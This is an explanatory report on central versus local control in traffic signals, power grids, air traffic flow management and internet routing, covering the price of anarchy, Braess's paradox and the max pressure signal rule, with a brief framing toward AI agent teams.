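# Central optimization and local rules in traffic, power, air traffic and internet routing, and what they suggest for AI agents

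## What do central and local control mean in these four systems?

Road traffic, electric power, air travel and the internet all run on networks whose parts must be coordinated. Traffic lights along a street, generators on a grid, aircraft bound for the same runway and the routers that pass data across the internet each affect their neighbors, and often parts far beyond them. Under central control, engineers gather information in one place, compute there what each part should do, and send out instructions. Under local control, also called distributed or decentralized control, each part follows a rule for reacting to what it finds around it, and engineers choose the rules so that the whole network works acceptably. Teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, present the same choice, since one agent can direct the others or all of them can deal with one another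 as peers.

### Four questions inside the word "centralized"

The word "centralized" combines four questions: who holds the information, who decides, who acts on the decision, and whether the controller, if there is one, runs on one machine or many. A system can be central in one of these respects and local in the rest.

Google operates two worldwide networks on different principles, and *A Decentralized SDN Architecture for the WAN* (Krentsel, Saran and colleagues, 2024) describes both. On B4, a central program collects the state of the links and the demand for traffic and computes paths for all of it, which the routers then use. On B2, routers share information about their links and free capacity with one another. The router where traffic enters picks the shortest path that seems to have room and asks the routers along it to reserve space. If one of them has filled up in the meantime, the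 entry router tries a different path. The paper also proposes a third design, in which every router sends its local state to all the others, so that each has a map of the entire network. Each router computes paths for the whole network but uses only those that start at itself. This gives every router information as complete as that of B4's central program, without a central controller. As long as the maps agree, the routers reach the same answer a single controller would have reached. When the maps briefly differ, traffic from two routers can crowd onto the same link.

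Whether a controller runs on one machine or many is another separate question. B4's controller acts as a single controller, but copies of it run on separate hardware in distant data centers, and a procedure called Paxos keeps the copies in agreement. *Orion*, a paper on Google's control software by Ferguson, Gribble and colleagues, calls the result "distributed, yet tightly-coupled". Engineers call such a controller logically centralized, and call a controller physically centralized if it sits on one machine or at one site. The difference matters most when something breaks. A physically centralized controller fails when its machine fails, while a replicated one survives that loss but not a software bug that all the copies share.

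Even network engineers confuse different kinds of central control. The blog post *Centralized Control Is Not Centralized Control Plane* (2015) objects that people mistake any central controller, view or policy for a centralized control plane. (The control plane is the part of a network that works out routes, as opposed to the part that forwards packets.) A controller's location is also a weak guide to whether control is central. ACS Lite, a program that adjusts traffic signals, runs the same logic on either a server at headquarters or a rugged computer at the roadside.

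### The two poles and the ground between them

A central optimizer is one decision-maker, or one logical program, that computes actions for many parts from a view of the whole. A local rule tells one part how to act on what it can observe itself or hear from its neighbors. A protocol is a set of local rules, with the messages that go with them, that independent parts agree on so they can coordinate without a common superior. B2's routers follow a protocol. A generator that raises its output when it senses the grid's frequency falling follows a local rule but not a protocol, because it exchanges no messages.

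Most working systems use hybrid control, in which a center sets goals or limits and local rules act within them. Often the center sets a target value, called a setpoint, that a local controller then maintains by itself. For example, a person sets a household thermostat to 20 degrees, and the device does the switching. *Chapter 2. Centralized and Distributed Control and Data Planes*, from a textbook on networks with programmable control, describes a continuum from fully distributed through logically centralized to strictly centralized control. This continuum is useful, but the design with a full map in every router doesn't fit clearly on it, because each router uses global information to make local decisions.

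### How the four systems divide the work

At a signalized intersection, a controller in a roadside cabinet switches the lights and, where there are sensors, can adjust the green time to the waiting vehicles. *Traffic Signal Program Handbook* (Balke, Sunkari and colleagues, 2023), written for American road agencies, describes several levels of coordination between intersections. In the simplest, engineers work out timing plans in advance for typical traffic, each controller switches plans by time of day, and satellite clocks keep neighboring signals in step without a link between them, so planning is central but operation is entirely local. With a communications link, a control center or a master controller in the field can monitor the signals and call up a different plan. Traffic-responsive systems use sensor data to choose among stored plans, but they change plans sparingly because each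 change puts the signals out of step for a while. Adaptive systems compute new timings as they go, some second by second and others once per signal cycle. Even in a central system, most controllers run the lights themselves, using timing parameters they receive over the link, as FHWA's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Central Traffic Signal Systems* explains.

A power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. The frequency of its alternating current, which should be 60 hertz in North America, falls when customers draw more power than generators put in. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of North American grids, divides the response by speed. If a large plant drops out, the momentum of all the other spinning machines slows the fall during the first seconds. Governors, which work on generators much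 as cruise control works on a car, detect the lower frequency and add power within seconds, without outside instruction. They halt the fall but do not bring frequency back to 60 hertz. A control center run by the area's balancing authority does that over one to ten minutes. Its computers typically poll their measurements every two to six seconds and send generators raise and lower signals or setpoints in megawatts. Bringing up reserves takes from ten minutes to hours. Timing largely explains this division between local and central control. In NERC's example from the western grid, frequency reached its lowest point about ten seconds after the loss, when a center working from polled data would have had only a few readings of the event.

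Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart minute by minute, each within a block of airspace. If two aircraft still come too close, equipment on board instructs the pilots to climb or descend without waiting for controllers. Flow management works further ahead and keeps the number of flights within what controllers and runways can handle. CANSO, the trade association of air traffic control providers, divides it into planning more than a week ahead, planning from a week to a day ahead, and measures on the day itself (*Air Traffic Flow Management (ATFM) Toolkit*, 2026). On the day, for example, a ground delay program can hold flights at their departure airports by assigning each a calculated take-off time that matches a landing slot. In Europe, a single Network Manager at EUROCONTROL handles flow management for 44 states and 68 en-route control centers, which saw 10.7 million flights in 2024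 (Cappellazzo, *EUROCONTROL as Network Manager*). Take-off slots are allotted centrally by a program called Computer Assisted Slot Allocation (EUROCONTROL, *ATFCM Operations Manual*, 2025). According to the Dutch air traffic control organization LVNL (2024), the slot arrives no earlier than two hours before the flight is due to leave its stand. The aircraft may take off from five minutes before to ten minutes after the stated time, which gives the tower room to fit it into the local queue when the airfield is congested.

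Internet routing has no Network Manager. Tens of thousands of separately owned networks use a protocol called BGP to tell their neighbors which addresses they can reach, and each network picks among the available routes by its own policy. Within a network, the owner can choose central or local control. Google uses a central controller for its B4 network and traditional protocols for B2. Under either design, each router forwards packets on its own in far less than a thousandth of a second, using tables already in its memory. If a link fails, the router can move traffic to a backup path prepared in advance. Finding good new paths takes longer, even under local control. Krentsel and colleagues report that B2 takes 107 seconds on average to settle after a change. B4 also runs traditional protocols beneath its central controller, as a fallback that provides connection but doesn't account for capacity.

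These sketches leave out one complication, which is that a center at one level can be a mere peer at the next. The Texas grid has a single balancing authority. The Eastern Interconnection, which covers most of the continent east of the Rockies, has many, each of them a center to its own generators and none in command of the others. They stay in balance through a shared formula, the area control error, which each computes for itself:

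$$ACE = (NI_A - NI_S) - 10B(F_A - F_S)$$

Here $NI_A$ is the actual net power flow out of the area, $NI_S$ is the scheduled flow, and $F_A$ and $F_S$ are the actual and scheduled frequency. $B$ is a negative number, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, that sets how much the area must help the rest of the grid when frequency departs from schedule. (The full version also corrects for meter errors.) In NERC's worked example, an area has arranged to buy 300 megawatts and is drawing 310, with frequency slightly high at 60.01 hertz and $B$ at −50. The first term gives −10 and the second adds 5, so the error is −5 and the area should generate 5 megawatts more. An operator who looked at frequency alone would have cut generation. Each area can calculate its error from its own meters and the shared frequency, so no one has to tell it how much to adjust.

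In air traffic, too, whether control is central depends on the area considered. In the United States, *Section 2. Organizational Responsibilities*, part of the Federal Aviation Administration's standing orders, gives one Command Center final authority over any flow measure between control facilities and leaves each facility free to adjust traffic within its own area. Several Asia-Pacific countries each manage demand within their own airspace, but they exchange data and follow common principles, so one country's measures can reach flights from another without a regional center. Flow management there is central within each country and works by protocol across the region.

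### Yardsticks

Four measures serve to compare designs, and a design can do well on one and badly on another.

Efficiency is how close a system comes to the best total result its equipment allows, measured in minutes of delay, fuel cost, or the share of capacity that carries traffic. The unit matters because a flight that waits half an hour at the gate has the same delay as one that circles for half an hour, but burns far less fuel. A ground delay program exists largely to move delay from the air to the ground.

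Safety is freedom from harm to people and equipment, and operators will give up a good deal of service for it. CANSO's list of measures includes the ground stop, which keeps flights from leaving for an affected airport. When frequency drops too far on a power grid, relays cut off blocks of customers within seconds or less to keep power on for the rest. In routing, the harm is mostly indirect, as when a hospital loses its connection.

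Blast radius is the share of a system that one failure can affect. Google defines it exactly for its networks as the number of traffic flows that fall short of their promised quality, divided by all flows. Its engineers add up this share over the duration of an incident to get a total in bad seconds. If half of the flows fall short for five seconds and a tenth still fall short for the next five, the total is 0.5 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 3 bad seconds.

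Recoverability is how quickly and reliably a system returns to service after a failure. Bad seconds measure part of this, because they increase the longer a repair takes. But an outage that hits half the network for two seconds and one that hits a hundredth of it for a hundred seconds both count as one bad second, and few operators would treat them alike. On a grid, NERC divides recovery into four stages, in which the fall in frequency stops, frequency rebounds, it holds steady, and it returns to normal. Governors do most of the work in the early stages, and the control center handles the last. Without the control center, excellent governors would stop the fall but not bring frequency back to normal.

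### Why the comparison is hard

Operators rarely run both designs on the same network. Google comes about as close as anyone, but its B2 network has about six times as many nodes as its B4 network, ten times as many links and thirty times as many flows. A difference in outages between them could therefore come from size as easily as from the type of control.

The best evidence would come from switching one network between designs, say on alternate weeks, and comparing the results. A city can sometimes do this with its traffic signals, but no one does it with a national grid. The next best evidence comes from natural experiments. For example, one region hands its power plants to a central market on a certain date, a similar neighbor does not, and researchers follow both.

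A before-and-after study without such a neighbor is weaker because demand, weather and fuel prices change in the meantime. Its result also depends on how bad conditions were before. Balke and colleagues advise agencies to reassess fixed timing plans periodically, and they list fewer complaints about outdated timing as a benefit of adaptive signals. A city that installs adaptive control on a street with a ten-year-old plan will measure the gain from updated timing along with the gain from adapting, and may credit all of it to the new system.

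Simulation removes that confusion because both designs face identical traffic and failures, but it can include only what its builders thought of. Krentsel and colleagues tested their decentralized design by simulating 1,000 days of events drawn from logs of Google's real network, using reaction times they had measured. They also simulated an imaginary protocol that responds instantly, to show how much loss came from slow reaction and how much from lack of capacity. This careful work supports a conclusion about speed. Their larger hope is that simpler control will mean fewer outages in which several bugs interact, but they say it will take years of deployment to find out. The simulator did not model the separate components of the central control system, where many such bugs would occur.

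Accident reports rank last as evidence of which design does better on average, because they cover only the days when something went wrong. Google's tally of root causes for its largest B4 outages shows where the trouble started on a centrally controlled network, but not how many outages a protocol would have produced on the same links. For learning how a design fails, I would rank accident reports first, ahead of any simulation, because large failures usually follow a chain of events that nobody had thought to model.

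## How much is lost when each part decides for itself?

Operators can rarely test two designs on the same network, but they can calculate a limit on how much central control could gain. The usual measure is the price of anarchy, which is the total cost when each part serves itself, divided by the lowest possible total cost. A ratio of 1 means central control could not lower the total, and a ratio of 1.3 means the total is 30 percent higher than under the best plan. A real central controller will gain less than this limit, because reaching the best plan would require complete knowledge, instant computation and everyone's obedience.

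The theory assumes so many drivers that no single one noticeably affects congestion. At equilibrium, nobody could arrive sooner by switching routes. Reaching this state doesn't require selfishness in the everyday sense. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) notes that a network protocol ends in the same state if it sends each packet along the path with the least delay.

### Pigou's two roads

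The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest case in 1920. One unit of traffic has to get from one town to another by either of two roads. The wide road takes 1 hour however many people use it. The narrow road takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the traffic is on it, so it is never slower than the wide one. Everyone therefore takes the narrow road, $x$ rises to 1, and the total travel time is 1 × 1 = 1. A planner would send half the traffic down each road, for a total of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the two totals, 1/0.75, or 4/3. Under the plan, half the drivers arrive in 30 minutes and the rest still take an hour, so no driver is better off when everyone chooses for themselves.

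The loss arises because each driver considers their own travel time but not the delay they cause others. When a share $x$ of drivers is on the narrow road, one more driver spends $x$ hours there and delays the others on it by a combined $x$ hours. The extra trip adds $2x$ hours in total. Total travel time is lowest when this equals the one hour that an extra trip adds on the wide road, at $x = 0.5$.

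Roughgarden and Tardos proved that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio for any network in which travel time rises linearly with traffic, however many roads and destinations it has. With steeper costs the ratio can be much larger. Suppose the narrow road takes $x^p$ hours, so that it stays fast until it is nearly full and then clogs. The selfish total is still 1, but a planner can now achieve a lot by holding a few drivers back. With $p$ = 4, sending 67 percent of the traffic down the narrow road cuts the time there to 12 minutes, and the total falls to 0.465. In general the price is

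$$\frac{1}{1 - p\,(p+1)^{-(p+1)/p}}$$

which gives 1.626 for squared costs, 1.896 for cubic costs and 2.151 for the fourth power, which American road planners commonly use. It grows without limit as $p$ rises. Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, showed that two parallel roads are enough to produce the worst case for each of these types of cost, so a more complicated map cannot make it any worse.

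Roughgarden and Tardos also found a limit that holds however sharply delays rise with traffic. Total travel time under selfish routing is never more than a planner would need to route twice as much traffic through the same network. An owner can therefore compensate for the lack of a planner by adding enough capacity, although doubling every link is expensive.

### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess found that a new road can make every trip longer. Tittel's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* works through an example in which 4,000 drivers must get past a mountain. They can cross a congested city and then take a long open road, or take another long open road first and then cross a second city. Crossing a city takes one minute for every hundred drivers in it, and an open road always takes 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so each needs 2,000/100 + 45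 = 65 minutes.

Now engineers open a tunnel from the first city to the second that takes no time to drive through. Even with all 4,000 drivers in it, a city takes only 40 minutes to cross, which is faster than the 45-minute road. So everyone drives through both cities and the tunnel, and each trip takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who returned to one of the old routes would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody switches back.

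Even a central planner would gain little from the tunnel. The best plan sends 500 drivers through it and 1,750 along each old route. The average trip then takes 64.7 minutes, about 19 seconds less than before the tunnel opened, so the price of anarchy is 80/64.7, or 1.24. The 500 tunnel drivers take 45 minutes, but the other 3,500 take 67.5, which is 2.5 minutes longer than before the tunnel opened. Closing the tunnel achieves nearly as much without slowing some drivers down to give others a faster trip.

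The best-known real case is New York's closure of 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, when traffic seemed to flow better than usual. One day is weak evidence, since drivers who had heard about the closure may have stayed away. Youn, Jeong and Gastner looked for the effect in models of real street maps in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2007). They closed the 246 street segments in their Boston network one at a time and found six whose closure shortened trips. There were seven such streets in London and twelve in New York. They modeled traffic between only one start and one destination in each city, and the streets would differ for another pair. Removing a wire from an electric circuit can similarly let more current through.

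### Estimates from real networks

Youn and colleagues also estimated the price of anarchy on real roads. They took the main roads of Boston and Cambridge from Google Maps, assumed that delay rises with the tenth power of traffic, and calculated the selfish and the best flows from Harvard Square to Boston Common. The price of anarchy peaked at 1.30, with 10,000 vehicles an hour. Similar calculations gave peaks of 1.24 in London and 1.28 in New York. Roughgarden's formula allows a price of anarchy of up to about 3.5 when delay rises that steeply.

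*The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues, 2016) found a higher figure using minute-by-minute average speeds from 2012 for more than 13,000 road segments in eastern Massachusetts. The researchers converted the speeds into traffic flows, assumed that drivers were at equilibrium, and inferred the delay functions and trip numbers that would explain those flows. Then they computed the best flows for the same trips. For the evening rush in April 2012, the price of anarchy averaged about 1.5 on each of three highway networks, and on one of them it passed 2.2 on some days. These figures depend on a rough conversion from speed to flow, and Zhang and colleagues call them estimates only.

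*How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) used data from real trips instead of models of delay. Tens of thousands of Singapore students carried sensors for a week, and the researchers compared how long their trips to school took with the best trips Google Directions offered for the same journeys. The ratio was between 1.11 and 1.22, depending on whether they used Google's times for heavy or light traffic. It was about 1 for students on buses and trains. For those who went by car, it was 1.40 against heavy-traffic times and 1.94 against light-traffic times. The 1.94 overstates what central routing could save, since no routing plan can empty the roads at rush hour.

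Sioux Falls, South Dakota, a standard test network in transport research, is at the low end. In *When is selfish routing bad?*, Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017) calculated a price of anarchy of about 1.005 there at median traffic. They also proved that when delay is a polynomial function of traffic, as in the usual road models, the price of anarchy in any network approaches 1 when traffic is very light or very heavy.

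Pigou's roads show why. With half a unit of traffic or less, the best plan puts everyone on the narrow road, and selfish drivers go there anyway. With ten units, selfish drivers send one unit down the narrow road and nine down the wide one. Their total travel time is 10, compared with 9.75 under the best plan, a ratio of only 1.03. The ratio reaches its maximum of 4/3 when there is exactly one unit of traffic. Worst cases occur only at particular loads, which a real city reaches for only part of the day, if at all.

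Pigou's example is also extreme because its narrow road takes no time when empty. Drivers rarely choose between a route of almost no length and one that takes an hour. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) adds a pattern found in real route choices to the theory. This excludes networks like Pigou's, so the worst-case limits on the loss can be lower.

The ratio also depends on what the total includes. If every driver in Pigou's example first spends an hour on some unavoidable stretch, the average trip takes 2 hours when drivers choose for themselves and 1.75 hours under the best plan. The loss is still a quarter of an hour per driver, but the ratio drops from 1.33 to 1.14. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, found in a study of Zurich that identical tolls can look much more or less efficient depending on how the analyst compares people's costs. Percentages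 are therefore hard to interpret without the amounts behind them. In a simulation described in *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), centrally planned routes cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30 percent, which was one to three minutes per driver.

Data networks show small average losses too. Qiu, Yang and colleagues simulated networks with realistic layouts and traffic in *On Selfish Routing in Internet-Like Environments*, and let users pick their own paths. Average delay came close to the optimum, but selfish users crowded certain links much more heavily than a planner would have, and their constant rerouting made traffic harder for the network's operator to predict. Average delay may not reflect these problems, and the crowding matters to an operator who wants spare capacity on every link in case another one fails.

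Spare capacity helps keep the average loss low. Roughgarden (2009) gives a bound for data networks in which a share $\beta$ of every link stays unused: delay under selfish routing is at most ½(1 + 1/√β) times the optimum. With half of each link free, the bound is 1.21. With a tenth free it is 2.08, so delay could still be about twice the optimum, though typical losses will be lower.

### What the center lacks

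On a mailing list for network operators, Wolff (2003) argued that this theory, which many had read as an argument for central control, vindicated the existing internet. The optimum was only 25 percent better, he wrote, and reaching it would take "global knowledge and infinite computing capacity". The second requirement is exaggerated, since the calculation for roads is well understood, but it does take time. Zhang and colleagues needed about ten hours on a workstation for their largest network, which had only 258 links, mostly to estimate who was traveling where.

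The need for knowledge is a more basic problem, and the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning of whole economies. He granted that economists had fully worked out the mathematics of the best allocation, but objected that nobody has the data to put into it. Much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", and the people who are there hold it. A central authority works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. Conditions also change too quickly for a board to collect all this knowledge and send back orders. Hayek didn't think local knowledge was enough, because people also need to know how their choices affect everyone else. He thought they could learn this from prices,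 in a compact form.

Hayek's argument applies only partly to engineered networks. A router can report a link's free capacity as a number without losing any information. The urgency of a driver's trip is much harder to report, because no sensor measures it and drivers would have reason to exaggerate. His point about speed applies everywhere, since even perfect measurements take time to reach the center.

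### How old can the data be?

A small model, with invented numbers, shows how coordination and stale data trade off. Suppose that coordinating a group of traffic signals from a center, compared with letting each follow a local rule, saves drivers $G$ = 60 minutes of waiting in every hour if the center's data is perfectly fresh. Suppose also that each second of age in the data takes back $c$ = 2 of those minutes. With data $d$ seconds old, the net saving is

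$$S(d) = G - c\,d$$

The break-even delay is $G/c$, or 30 seconds. Compared with the local rules, the center saves 40 minutes an hour when its data is 10 seconds old and loses 30 minutes an hour when its data is 45 seconds old.

The age of the data depends on the time between readings and the time needed to compute and send instructions. If the center takes readings every 20 seconds and then needs 15 seconds to act, its instructions use data between 15 and 35 seconds old, or 25 on average, and it saves 10 minutes an hour. If conditions start changing twice as fast, $c$ rises to 4, the break-even delay falls to 15 seconds, and the same center loses 40 minutes an hour. Governors on a power grid likewise act before the control center because conditions can change too fast for central instructions to keep up.

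The straight line is a simplification. In Pigou's example, a planner who misses the best split by a share $e$ of the traffic ends up with a total of $0.75 + e^2$. Missing it by a tenth adds only 0.01, and the planner loses the whole advantage only when $e$ reaches 0.5. If the error grows steadily with the age of the data, slightly stale data does little harm, and most of the loss comes later. At half the break-even delay, the planner has lost a quarter of the gain, compared with half in the straight-line model.

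Local rules can also suffer from old data if they rely on messages, as the routers on Google's B2 network do. The center's disadvantage then depends on how much older its data is than the data the parts would otherwise use.

### Conflict of interest and lack of information

Parts that decide for themselves can do badly because their interests conflict or because they don't know enough, and the two problems have different remedies. Roughgarden and Tardos make this distinction, and the price of anarchy measures only the loss from conflict. A useful test for conflict is whether the parts would still choose badly if each knew everything. Pigou's drivers would, since they already know how long both roads take.

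Prices can mend a conflict. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) gives the standard rule, which sets the toll on each road equal to the delay that one more driver imposes on the others:

$$\tau = f \times \ell'(f)$$

Here $f$ is the traffic on the road under the best plan and $\ell'(f)$ is how fast travel time rises with traffic. On Pigou's narrow road this comes to 0.5 × 1, a toll worth half an hour. The half-hour trip on the narrow road plus the toll then equals the hour on the wide road, and half the drivers take each. But drivers are no better off than before, because the whole gain of 0.25 goes to the toll collector. They benefit only if the money comes back to them, for example through lower taxes.

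Each road needs its own toll. *Selfish routing games with priority lanes* (2026) proves that priority lanes lead to the best flow if each lane's price reflects the delay its users cause, but that a single price for all lanes can leave the loss close to the full 4/3. So although tolls let drivers choose their own routes, someone still has to know the traffic on every road to set them.

Rules and agreements can also reduce the loss, as closing Braess's tunnel does. Neighboring internet providers often hand traffic to each other in ways that suit the sender and burden the receiver. In *Negotiation-Based Routing Between Neighboring ISPs* (Mahajan, Wetherall and Anderson, 2005), pairs of providers exchanged coarse rankings of the possible paths and chose jointly. The result came close to the global optimum without a central controller. A later paper by the same researchers, *Mutually Controlled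 Routing with Independent ISPs*, presents Wiser, an extension of BGP in which each provider picks paths that balance its own costs against its neighbors'.

Tolls and treaties don't help when the parts already share a goal. Google's routers all serve one owner, so when their maps of the network disagree, only faster or better communication can help. How much communication a problem needs varies widely. Under the assumptions of its model, a local traffic signal rule called max pressure provably keeps queues from growing without end whenever any signal timing could, and it needs information only about the queues next to each intersection. But some voltage problems on power lines provably can't be solved without communication.

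In many real cases, some of the loss comes from missing information and some from each part choosing for itself. Monnot and colleagues compared each Singapore student with the fastest one who left the same neighborhood for the same school at about the same time by the same means. Excluding the fastest students, the median student took 4 minutes and 40 seconds longer. Drivers who knew all the routes would not lose that much time at equilibrium, which suggests that some students lacked information, though some may have preferred a cheaper or cooler trip. A navigation app could help those who lacked information. In Braess's example, however, an app that told drivers about the tunnel would lengthen everyone's trip from 65 minutes to 80. Zhang and colleagues propose that navigation apps add to each road's travel time the delay that a driver would cause others there, and recommend routes on that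 basis. Some drivers who followed the advice would arrive later than they had to, and they could switch to another app.

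## Do centrally coordinated traffic signals beat signals that decide alone?

Unlike drivers, who pick their own routes, signals owned by one road agency share one goal. Central control can therefore improve on local control only by using information that a single intersection lacks. Researchers have compared the two in many simulations. Each performs better in some of them, and the result often depends on details such as whether the signals give pedestrians time to cross. There is little evidence from real streets, and the main trials compared a new controller with an old timing plan rather than central control with local control.

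### What a center adjusts

Engineers describe a coordinated timing plan with three numbers for each signal. The cycle length is the time the signal takes to serve every direction once. The green split is how it divides that time between directions. The offset is the time between the start of green at one intersection and the start of green for the same stream of traffic at the next. Engineers typically set the offset to the driving time between the two intersections, as Ahmed, Liu and Gayah explain in *C-MP* (2024). If the intersections are 300 meters apart and cars travel at 15 meters a second, the second signal turns green 20 seconds after the first. A group of cars that starts together, called a platoon, then drives through both.

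Offsets are hard to choose locally. Both signals must run the same cycle length, or the offset drifts. Traffic in the opposite direction also needs 20 seconds to travel between the signals, so for those drivers the first signal should turn green 20 seconds after the second. Both directions can have ideal timing only if 40 seconds is a whole number of cycles. With a 60-second cycle, the planner has to favor one direction or compromise. A grid of streets has many such conflicts, and no intersection can resolve them using only data on its own queues.

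SCOOT, developed in Britain, and SCATS, developed in Sydney, adjust all three numbers as traffic changes, as Day and Bullock describe in *Investigation of Self-Organizing Traffic Signal Control with Graphical Signal Performance Measures* (2016). A central computer gathers sensor readings from across the network and sends new settings to the roadside controllers. TUC (traffic-responsive urban control) is also central and calculates green times for all the signals together from the queues on all the roads. Two American systems, OPAC and RHODES, drop the fixed cycle and compute green times from predicted arrivals. Researchers disagree about whether to call these two central, because they combine calculations at each intersection with a layer that links the intersections.

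Central systems cost more to install and run. A city also cannot easily build one a few intersections at a time, according to *Efficient Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control for Large-Scale Congested Urban Networks* (Tsitsokas, Kouvelas and Geroliminis, 2021). These drawbacks have led many researchers to look for a local rule that does nearly as well.

### The max pressure rule

The most studied local rule is max pressure, which gives green to the movements with the largest difference between the queue behind the signal and the queue beyond it. Tassiulas and Ephremides devised it for radio networks in the early 1990s, and Varaiya and others adapted it to traffic signals about twenty years later. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, set out the steps. The controller first gives each movement, from a road $l$ onto a road $m$, a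 weight:

$$w(l,m) = x(l,m) - \sum_{p} r(m,p)\,x(m,p)$$

Here $x(l,m)$ is the number of cars waiting to make the movement, $x(m,p)$ is the number waiting on the next road to go on to road $p$, and $r(m,p)$ is the share of cars on the next road that continue to $p$. The controller multiplies each weight by the rate at which that movement discharges cars on green, then adds the results for each phase, a set of movements that can have green together. The phase with the highest total, called its pressure, gets green for the next interval.

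Suppose 12 cars are waiting to go east and 10 are queued downstream, while 8 cars are waiting to go north and 1 is queued downstream. The weights are 12 − 10 = 2 and 8 − 1 = 7. If both movements discharge at the same rate, the northbound cars get green although their queue is shorter. The eastbound cars would get green only if they could discharge more than 3.5 times as fast. A rule that served the longest queue would instead send the eastbound cars to join the queue of 10.

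Subtracting one queue from the other makes sense if the aim is to keep the sum of the squared queues small, which penalizes long queues more than short ones. Moving one car from a queue of 12 to a queue of 10 lowers the sum by 2, from 144 + 100 = 244 to 121 + 121 = 242. Moving one car from a queue of 8 to a queue of 1 lowers it by 12, from 65 to 53. The largest difference always gives the largest drop, and a controller can find that difference by counting cars on the roads next to it, without forecasting demand.

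### What the guarantee covers

In 2013 Varaiya proved that max pressure keeps queues from growing without end whenever any signal timing could. A timing can do this only if it gives every movement enough green time to discharge cars faster than they arrive. Suppose two crossing streams can each discharge 1,800 cars an hour on constant green, and that 900 and 720 cars an hour arrive. They need 50 and 40 percent of the green time, which leaves 10 percent spare. If 900 and 1,000 arrive, they need about 106 percent, and no controller can stop the queues from growing.

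The proof follows the sum of squared queues, written $|X|^2$, from one interval to the next. Varaiya showed that under max pressure its expected change, given the current queues, satisfies

$$E\big[\,|X(t+1)|^2 - |X(t)|^2\,\big] \le k - \varepsilon\,|X(t)|$$

for some positive constants $k$ and $\varepsilon$. Once $|X|$ exceeds $k/\varepsilon$, the right side is negative and the queues tend to shrink. Over a long period the average of $|X|$ therefore cannot exceed $k/\varepsilon$. But $\varepsilon$ gets smaller as demand approaches capacity, so the limit can be very high. A network in which everyone waits ten minutes at every light would satisfy the theorem as long as the wait stopped growing.

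The theorem also assumes that a road can hold any number of cars. A real block 150 meters long holds about 20 cars in each lane, and when it is full, the cars waiting to enter it cannot move even on green. The model also assumes that every turn has its own queue, that the shares of cars making each turn are fixed, and that a car joins the next queue as soon as it leaves the last one. Some later versions account for limited road space. One measures each queue as a share of the space on its road, so a movement into a full road never gets a positive weight. Another, by Li and Jabari, keeps the guarantee when roads inside the network have limited space, but still lets queues at the edge grow to any length.

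Ahmed and colleagues show how max pressure can cause needless delay. A platoon of seven cars is driving freely along a main road. Four have yet to reach an intersection and three have just passed it, while three other cars wait on the side street. The main road's weight is 4 − 3 = 1 and the side street's is 3, so the signal changes and splits the platoon. The rule counts the three cars past the intersection against the main road, although they are moving out of the way. Ahmed and colleagues propose a version that also measures speed and gives moving cars more weight before the intersection and less beyond it. In this example, the main road would keep its green. They proved that this version keeps the guarantee, and in their simulations it produced green waves in both directions along a main road without preset offsets.

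Changing the lights also takes time. Al Asif and colleagues simulated six versions of the rule on a grid of 64 signals, allowing 3 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of red in all directions for each change. A signal that changed every 15 seconds would lose a third of its time to these changes. The interval between decisions strongly affected delay in all six versions, and the best interval differed between versions.

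### Central against local control in simulation

*Centralised versus decentralised signal control of large-scale urban road networks* (Manolis, Pappa and colleagues, 2018) compared TUC with two local methods, max pressure and the scheduling method from SURTRAC, in a simulation of the center of Chania, Greece. In SURTRAC, each intersection treats approaching cars as jobs and works out the best order in which to serve them. TUC and max pressure both kept up their performance in all traffic conditions, and both needed less computation than the scheduling method. The methods differed mainly in what they required. The two local methods needed frequent and fairly accurate measurements, while TUC could manage with less but needed communication lines to every intersection. TUC also changed its signal timings less abruptly, which disturbed road users less.

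When central control does better, offsets seem to be the main reason. *Design and Performance Analysis of Urban Traffic Control Systems* compared central, partly central and local designs on several road networks. It found that central systems generally did better and that most of their advantage came from setting offsets. The gap closed in a second model, in which drivers could change routes in response to traffic. *A comparative study of centralised and decentralised architectures for network traffic control* (Sha and Chow, 2019) likewise found that local control did almost as well as central control once drivers received and acted on live traffic information. Drivers who leave a crowded street do some of the balancing that a center would otherwise do, which makes a center less necessary. Their route choices can still raise total travel time above the minimum, as measured by the price of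 anarchy.

Day and Bullock tested a different local rule, which the computer scientist Carlos Gershenson had proposed in 2005. Gershenson's signals switch when enough cars are approaching a red light, and avoid cutting off cars that are about to cross. In the original simulation, green waves formed without coordination. But the simulated city had no turning traffic, and cars that left on one side came back in on the other, which helped groups of cars settle into a pattern. Day and Bullock made a similar loop of four intersections and got similar waves, and a weaker pattern appeared even under ordinary sensor-controlled signals.

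They then simulated ten intersections based on downtown Anderson, Indiana, to compare the local rule with a coordinated plan in which sensors could adjust the greens. They ran both designs with the traffic they had optimized the plan for, and again with less east-west traffic and more north-south traffic. They ran each case with and without a pedestrian crossing period in every green. The table gives the total vehicle delay, in hours per hour of traffic.

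| Traffic | Pedestrian periods | Coordinated plan | Local rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | No | 53.1 | 32.8 | −38% |
| As planned | Yes | 40.9 | 56.7 | +39% |
| Changed | No | 113.4 | 50.0 | −56% |
| Changed | Yes | 75.6 | 71.4 | −6% |

Without pedestrians, the local rule switched about every 16 seconds on average and completed a cycle in about half the time of the coordinated plan, so drivers who hit a red light did not wait long. Pedestrians need time to cross, which made the local rule's cycles nearly as long as the plan's. The local rule then lost the benefit of quick switching and still had no offsets to line up the greens.

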